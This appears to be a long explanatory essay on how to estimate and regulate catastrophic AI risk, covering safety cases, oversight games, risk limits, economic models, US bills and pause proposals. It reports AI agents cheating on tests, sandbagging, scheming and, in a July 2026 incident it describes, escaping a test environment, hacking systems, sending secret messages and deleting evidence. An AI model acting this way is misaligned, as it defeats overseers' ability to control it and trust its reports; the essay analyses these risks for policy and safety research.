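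A smaller survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, asked 111 AI experts about the arguments as well. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the second part of the argument above, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Many of the people whose opinions count as evidence may therefore not have considered the main argument. Both surveys also predate the 2026 tests.

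Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work from past cases, as insurers do, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. For AI extinction neither exists, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise overestimating the chance of rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million usually loses 0.0001 points out of a possible 1. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

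Defenders of these numbers reply that governments can't avoid making a judgement, since inaction makes sense only if the risk is small or can't be reduced. Scott Alexander argued in another 2024 essay that a number is clearer than a word like "unlikely", even with no model behind it. The doubts apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Even 0.38% would mean an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

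The last point is enough to justify research and cheap precautions, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose. It can't justify a very costly policy, because nobody has shown that the forecasters' figure is more accurate than one a thousand times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what the numbers can support, but their criticism doesn't show that the risk is small.

### Severity and untested steps

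Within each pathway, the evidence gets thinner as the outcome gets worse. Researchers have thousands of examples of cheating by AI systems, a few of agents breaking into real systems, and none of an AI surviving a determined attempt to shut it down.

But the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of untested steps than on the severity of the outcome. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people might be worse than the slow decay of a country's institutions, yet the evidence about it is better. Epidemiologists know from past outbreaks how diseases spread and kill, so the main unknown is how much AI would help someone start one. There is no comparable record of societies that handed their decisions to AI agents.

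The relation also changes with time. Between April and December 2026, the evidence that AI can carry out a serious cyberattack became much stronger, while the evidence on extinction barely changed.

Nobody could have observed an extinction, so the steps that would come before it are more informative. The case for worrying about misalignment would be weaker if AI agents never cheated or never left their test environments.

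Governments may therefore have to act before they have good evidence about the worst outcomes. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition warns that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or harmful, but that waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. The 2025 edition described two partial remedies. Developers could be required to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, or governments and companies could decide in advance which new evidence would trigger which precautions. For misalignment, one agent that kept itself running despite its developer's best efforts to stop it would be much stronger evidence than a thousand more cases of models cheating on programming tests.

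## Applying safety arguments and risk limits to AI

Before Brookhaven started its collider, physicists wrote down why they thought it was safe. Some AI developers now do the same in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies.

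### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unlikely to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do such harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. The model fell short on both in DeepMind's tests, and either shortfall would have been enough. Because the argument rests on what the model can do, DeepMind did not have to establish what the model is trying to do, which is harder.

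Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months looking for flaws. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praise the clarity of the argument but doubt that causing severe harm requires much stealth. They cite the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a faulty trading program that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, fits less well because they define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that ordinary checks can fail, but not that a model could deliberately make them fail.

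The reviewers thought the tests were moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. It might have better tools in real use, or it might have deliberately done badly on the tests, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging would undermine the evidence on both stealth and situational awareness, so the two lines of defence are less independent than they look. Physicists never had this problem, because gold nuclei behave the same whether or not they are being tested.

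Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how much confidence such arguments deserve. They took a small piece of a model safety case about hacking, with seven parts that all had to hold. With 95% confidence in each part, they could be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. They expected 99.3% to be very hard to reach wherever a part depends on a judgement about the future. To make such judgements reproducible, they had language models play a panel of experts, but such a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

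Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that most AI safety cases try to justify releasing a finished model because its developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only one step in that process. For AI, this could mean changing how a model is trained so that it never learns to help with biological weapons. The advice is sound but harder to follow than in aviation, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas engineers know fairly well how the shape of a wing affects flight.

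### What a possible flaw adds to the risk

Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1% if there were one. All three figures are invented. Ord and colleagues' formula for argument failure then gives

10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>.

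The risk is a thousand times the developer's figure of one in a million, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw in the argument. Refining that figure would waste effort. The developer would do better to have outsiders look for flaws, or to limit the damage if the argument is wrong.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this for an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. DeepMind's safety case left too many doubts to support that plan, so the team narrowed it to writing product code and added checks on that code. Even then, the team asked management only to pay for more safeguards and evidence, and postponed the decision on whether to use the model.

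Now suppose the developer had admitted to a 5% risk, with the other figures unchanged:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.046.

The total falls slightly, to 4.6%, because the risk given a flaw is now lower than the argument's own estimate. If the risk given a flaw were 20%, the total would rise, but only to 6.5%. So the formula can show that a claim of near-certain safety is overconfident, but it does not support a high estimate. Even the one in a thousand depends on the invented 1%, which someone who thinks AI could hardly cause a catastrophe under any circumstances would replace with a much smaller number.

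Arguments for doom can be flawed too. AI Impacts quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". He and Nate Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The team that studied the robot manufacturer also laid out the book's argument as if it were a safety case, with four claims:

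1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. Its goals will not be compatible with human survival.
3. It will overpower any attempt to control it.
4. People will get no second chance.

The team suspected that it would be hard to dismiss every serious doubt about this argument. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it (another invented figure), there is a 66% chance that all four are true. That is a terrible risk but far from certainty. The remaining 34% isn't all safe either, because the book's argument leaves out catastrophes that weaker systems might cause, for example through human misuse.

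### No theory, no cosmic rays

The physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed nearly the worst case and still found that the air would not burn. The same method fails for AI because the worst case is a system with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Kovarik and colleagues assume such a system, and under that assumption the argument they examine leads to extinction. A safety argument for AI therefore has to show that the system's abilities are limited or that people can control it. No settled theory predicts either, so developers have to rely on tests.

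AI systems have no natural precedent like the one for colliders. Cosmic rays had already produced collisions more violent than any collider's, but AI Impacts points out that no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. The closest thing to a cosmic-ray argument is probably a step in DeepMind's safety case. Companies have employed people for a long time, and ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled of them from sabotaging or taking over the business. DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

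The reviewers consider this analogy weak because AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to check, and many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once. The reviewers also found no case studies supporting DeepMind's claim about human employees.

Developers do have years of experience with weaker models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance as developers use more computing power for training. These patterns have held while models grew a millionfold. But they come from observation, so they may break down beyond the observed range. They also predict scores on technical measures, not whether a model will try to deceive its developer.

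Particular abilities can appear suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest test network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A safety case based on Sol's failure could have been sound without applying to the next model. Under its testing rules, DeepMind assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, any others developed before the next scheduled test will too. The reviewers point out that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and that developers are working hard to add many of them.

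One possible remedy is to have trusted, weaker models supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a "guard" tries to stop an opponent. They rated the models the way chess players are rated, and estimated how often the guard would win if the opponent were 400 points stronger in general ability. In chess, a player with that advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. The estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, each watching a somewhat stronger model, wherever that would help.

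| Game | What the guard must do | Guard's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge tossing a coin would be right in half the debates, so even the best result is barely better than chance. The trends also differ between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better guards but hardly better opponents, while in Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponent more. Experience with weaker models therefore doesn't show whether supervision will get easier or harder unless people know which game the real situation resembles. The games were also simple, and the models were only playing the part of deceivers.

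### The Compton constant and Russell's limits

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, had helped correct the collider argument about vacuum decay twenty years earlier. The paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark wants the companies trying to build such an AI to calculate this probability. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also wants several companies to agree on a method. Their figures would then be comparable, but any flaw in the method would affect all of them.

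The name "Compton constant" is a little misleading, because Compton's three in a million was probably a limit, while the constant is an estimate to compare with such a limit. Some later sources also misquote Compton's figure. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, and a news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as one in three million.

PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That figure is close to the guard's failure rate in three of the four games. But the paper says that using its method to estimate the real risk would require results from more realistic tests.

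Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a specific limit. In December 2025 he gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. The table compares this with other proposals, assuming a world population of eight billion.

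| Who proposed it | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, for AI that answers humanity's greatest questions | Perhaps as high as 2%, once | 160 million |
| Arthur Compton, for the atomic bomb | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Stuart Russell, for AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Adrian Kent, for colliders | 10<sup>−15</sup> a year | 8 millionths of a death a year |

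In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is stricter than the American limit for damage to a reactor's core, which Engels and colleagues give as one in 10,000 a year. But his extinction limit is very lenient relative to that figure, because it treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. Kent compared numbers of deaths and got a factor of a billion. Russell also says that the risk from AI should be no worse than the risk from asteroids, a standard that Kent rejected for colliders.

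The obvious objection is that nobody can tell whether an AI system meets any of these limits. Russell himself told the lawyers that giving a reliable percentage is "very difficult", partly because people don't understand how the systems work. He would put the burden of proof on developers, and said in a statement for the US Senate that they should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, that would amount to a ban. If a developer's argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, the developer would have to show that the risk was below 1 in 10 million even if the argument was wrong.

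A limit can still be informative when the estimates are far above it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 25%. Even spread over a century, Pichai's 10% is 100,000 times Russell's limit. These are guesses, and the true risk could be far lower, but people who believe their own guesses can't also claim that the risk is within the limit.

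### Thresholds that companies can test

Companies in other industries work with numerical risk limits that they don't choose themselves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that America's aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

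AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a major cyberattack, the company has to add safeguards. This largely avoids the objection to Russell's limits, because people can test abilities. But a threshold only determines when safeguards are needed, and someone still has to decide how well they must work.

AI companies are vague about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 4% for how well it defines the risk it will tolerate. The company promises to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and has no criteria for accepting risks from misalignment. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on capabilities, and to justify what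 they accept, but they still choose the level themselves. Kent had warned about this problem in the Brookhaven case, where the people who wanted to run the experiment also judged what counted as safe.

Many companies also look only at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is what rival models can already do, every release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of small, acceptable steps could then add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

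Numerical limits are more practical for smaller disasters. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Over several years, people could compare such a limit with what happened. But the limit would have to cover the whole industry, because if ten models each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 65%.

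### Approval before release

Brookhaven's director could decide whether to start RHIC, and one safety argument covered the collider's planned ten-year run. AI companies, by contrast, release new models several times a year, in competition with each other. If each attempt to control a new system has a probability p of failing permanently, Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after n attempts as (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 1%, that chance drops to a half after 69 attempts, which would take about three and a half years at 20 releases a year. To keep the total risk over ten years below Compton's three in a million, each release would have to stay below about 1.5 in 100 million. The total risk would be lower if the models had the same weaknesses, since they would then tend to fail or succeed together.

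A company that sets itself a strict limit may lose business to one that doesn't. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him the companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards (ARI, 2026). That month, Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves (Schiff, 2026).

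By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
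| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to giving AI a single point of control. Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the developer and leave the decision to a regulator, which is much of what Kent wanted for colliders. The requirement would also apply to every company at once, so none would lose business to an American rival by being careful. But it would not bind developers in other countries, and the regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept and how to judge a safety case.

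A check at release may also come too late. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, and DeepMind wrote its safety case about a model used inside the company. Unlike a collider, which is harmless until someone turns it on, an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this better by having government staff test models before companies use them internally.

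Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. They call that a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

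## Applying fat-tail reasoning, disputed models and research pauses to AI

A regulator with the power to block an AI model would still have to weigh a risk that nobody can calculate. Economists, climate modellers and biologists have dealt with such risks, and some of their methods suit AI better than others.

### A tail with nothing to measure

Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected loss from a climate catastrophe can be infinite. Weitzman assumed that people estimate the spread of future consumption from a limited record of measurements.

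Fat-tail reasoning needs a quantity that varies in size, such as degrees of warming, and researchers have not agreed on one for AI. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it has a probability but no tail. Someone could fit a fat-tailed curve to the yearly damage from AI accidents, but records of ordinary accidents don't cover loss of control, so the curve wouldn't either. Climate scientists can at least use the physics of feedbacks to connect 3°C of warming to 10°C.

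Weitzman's warning that a short record provides little evidence about extreme events applies to AI. So does the version of his argument that assumes a floor under consumption, which requires only a probability and a finite loss.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a model of this simpler kind to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes that AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 10% but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone.

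He bounds the loss by the value people place on their own lives. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they consume in a year. If today's consumption is 1 and η, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, this makes the utility of a year of life

u(C) = 7 − 1/C.

The utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Weitzman used the same formula without the 7, which put no limit on the loss. Jones instead counts death as zero, so the loss from extinction is the value of people's remaining years, which is large but finite.

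Adding up all future years, with less weight on later ones, his formula gives a total of 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. AI is worth having if the chance of surviving it is more than 325 ÷ 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The results for other assumptions are as follows:

| Risk aversion (η) | Faster growth | Infinite wealth at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
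|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures in the last column are so high because a longer life, unlike extra money, doesn't lose value as people get richer. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Even the lowest figure in the table is about two million times Russell's proposed limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Russell was limiting the danger alone, whereas Jones weighs the danger against the benefits. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

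The answers can change abruptly with the risk. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. If η is 1, people should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and give them a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start. Nobody knows the risk from AI to within a factor of ten, let alone two, and Jones says his yearly figures are "completely made up". The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding whether to go ahead.

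### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build the technology. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they make safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when facing a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

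In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations, and giving them even a modest weight raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output.

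Because Jones had to guess most of these inputs, he also ran ten million simulations with inputs chosen at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The zeros arise because the model has a threshold. With the other inputs from his main example, his formula gives zero spending if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Spread evenly, that is nearly 0.4% a decade, for which the formula gives spending of about 5% of output. The other forecasters put the chance at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade, which is below the threshold, so the formula gives zero.

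Taking the zero literally would be a mistake, because the model includes no cheap precautions that work unusually well. In it, spending the first 1% of a year's output removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and would be worth paying for even if the risk were much lower.

The minister and economist Andrew Leigh points out in a lecture for the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that none of this requires a fat tail. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that even a low risk is worth paying to reduce. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind. An argument based on all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and they don't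 think a democratic government could act on it.

### When delay is also dangerous

Spending more on safety is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but slowing AI down could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Considering only people who are already alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and a successful AI would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%.

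But the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so expected years of life can't be all that matters. Bostrom left out the aim of minimising extinction risk. He says in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this aim would need to be considered before deciding which timing is best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

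With less extreme assumptions, the benefits of speed and delay are closer in size. At Jones's death rate of 1%, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, and an AI that halved the rate would save 40 million of them. Delaying that AI by a year would therefore lose as many lives, in expectation, as a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that each extra year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If so, the delay would save about twice as many lives as it lost.

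McAleese also considers what else might destroy humanity while people wait. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001% a year, but engineered diseases and other new technologies are more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. That leaves roughly 0.07% a year from everything else, much less than McAleese's one point. These are all guesses, though, and safety research might lower the risk much more slowly than he supposes.

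Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* uses Jones's model to calculate how long a pause should be. The original code could return an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. Under the corrected code from August 2025, a pause is worthwhile given some assumptions.

A rival complicates all these calculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's AI would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's would have a 6% chance. If the careful company is 70% likely to finish first, the overall risk is 3.2%. If only the careful company pauses, the risk rises to 6%. If both pause and use the time to halve their risks, it falls to 1.6%. A joint pause is therefore best and a pause by the careful company alone is worst, but every company can believe it is the careful one.

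Defenders of delay reply that many of its harms are reversible. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts ordinary disasters, after which people rebuild, with extinction, which leaves nobody to do so. A society that waits ten years for faster growth can still have it afterwards. This is a good reason to lean towards caution when only money is at stake, but a weaker one when delay holds back medicine, because people who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it. It doesn't answer the argument about rivals, since a careless rival could cause the extinction that the pause was meant to prevent.

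### Comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe

Researchers who disagree about nuclear winter could give their models the same inputs and see where the results diverge. Ross says the National Academies committee divided the subject into six steps, from how countries might use nuclear weapons to what would happen to human societies.

Forecasters could do something similar for AI. They would first agree on a scenario, such as a model with certain abilities running in a million copies under certain safeguards. Each forecaster would then separately estimate the chances that the model pursues a harmful aim, that people fail to notice, that it escapes and that nobody can stop it. Two forecasters whose overall estimates differ by a factor of eight might find that they disagree about only one step.

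In Jones's model, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe from AI is 4.9%, far below what Bostrom would accept. That limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, and to 91% if it brings infinite wealth as well and people give more weight to the future. Much of the gap between Jones and Bostrom therefore depends on how much longer AI would let people live, and their disagreement isn't mainly about how dangerous AI is.

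The comparison would be harder to finish than the one for nuclear winter, because forecasters have no unit for measuring an AI's tendency to resist control. In the nuclear winter dispute, both sides measure soot in tonnes, and a survey of the cities could show how much there is to burn. Tests of present AI models could supply shared inputs for the early steps, but the later steps would still depend on judgement.

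### Developers who warn and profit

Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories have tended to find a smaller danger from nuclear winter, which suited their employers. The interests of AI developers are less clear. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, quotes Jones as saying that these developers think AI could be more important than electricity but also more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei urged AI companies, including his own, to slow down in September 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

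A warning can help a company by advertising how powerful its product is, or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It can also frighten customers and lead to regulation that hurts the company. So a developer's warning isn't strong evidence of danger, but the fact that the developer profits from its product isn't a reason to dismiss it. Berg's warning about recombinant DNA was more persuasive because he gave up his own experiment. A leading company gives up less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, though asking everyone may also be the only request that would work.

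A company's motive for calling its own model safe is much clearer than its motive for issuing warnings, because it wants to sell the model. Outsiders have more reason to check the safety claim than to argue about whether the warnings are sincere.

### Demands for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such demands can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the information and have reasons to withhold it. Lawyers advise them not to write down dangers, in case the documents turn up in court.

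Casper and colleagues also see demands for more evidence as a familiar delaying tactic. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress that it should not act against tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made much the same argument. A clean safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of disaster was below about 28% per flight.

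The case for waiting is better than the comparison with tobacco suggests. By 1965 there was already good evidence that smoking killed people, but the evidence on extinction from AI is thin. Rules based on a bad guess can also do harm, as when early restrictions on recombinant DNA delayed work on insulin. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five should have disclosed those ties, but their failure to do so doesn't make the argument wrong.

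The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which require them to register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence and impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they propose, and the United States had fully adopted one.

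This is a persuasive case for making companies report what they know. It doesn't by itself support a pause in AI development, which is about as large a commitment as a policy can require. Frank, writing about climate economists, adds that experts who advise governments should be honest about their uncertainty and consider the harm that each kind of mistake would do. By that standard, an adviser shouldn't leave out a possible catastrophe because its probability is unknown, or make the probability sound better established than it is.

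### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused this work.

Calls to slow AI development grew louder in 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), senior staff at these companies asked the US government in July to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Senator Sanders (2026) cites the escape of OpenAI's agents that month. He writes that over 1,000 of them got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages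 and deleted evidence, and that none told a human. World leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said that the situation required "practical solutions".

The conditions that let biologists pause their research in 1974 are only partly present for AI. Few companies can train the most advanced models, so a pause would need fewer participants than the biologists' did. But those companies compete with each other and raise their own money, so no funder can make them comply as the NIH did with university biologists. Berg and his colleagues could also stop their own experiments, while the employees who signed the July letter had to ask the government to stop their employers.

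The benefits of advanced AI are more like those of recombinant DNA than those of mirror life, since few people would give up advanced AI permanently. A temporary pause is easier to defend, especially if people can keep using existing models. They would lose only what the next models could have done for them during the pause.

Verifying a pause may be easier in AI than it was in biology, because training a leading AI model takes a huge amount of computing power, while a molecular biologist could work in an ordinary laboratory. Casper and colleagues propose making developers report how much computing power they use and where their clusters are. A regulator could use those reports to check a pause at home, but checking one abroad would require inspections that other countries might refuse. Verification would also get harder if developers learned to train equally capable models with less hardware.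 The AI Futures Project's plan would spread power among more companies and countries, which might stop any one of them from dominating but would give inspectors more places to check.

### Learning during a pause

Biologists got most of their reassuring evidence only after the recombinant DNA moratorium ended. AI researchers could learn more during a pause than they did, because AI researchers already have models to study. They could investigate why agents cheat, test ways of supervising them and try to repeat each other's results.

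They couldn't find out how a much more capable system would behave. If the danger is invisible to science, as Kovarik and colleagues think possible, a longer wait might not settle the question either. This makes a pause less valuable, but not worthless. In the earlier example of a possible epidemic, a pause that revealed the danger only one time in ten would still prevent twice as much harm as it caused.

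There is a case for pausing late. McAleese points out that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can study the techniques developers will actually use. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should often move quickly to build a system with human-level abilities, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

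A late pause would provide better evidence, but the dangerous system would already exist and, like OpenAI's agents, might escape during a test.
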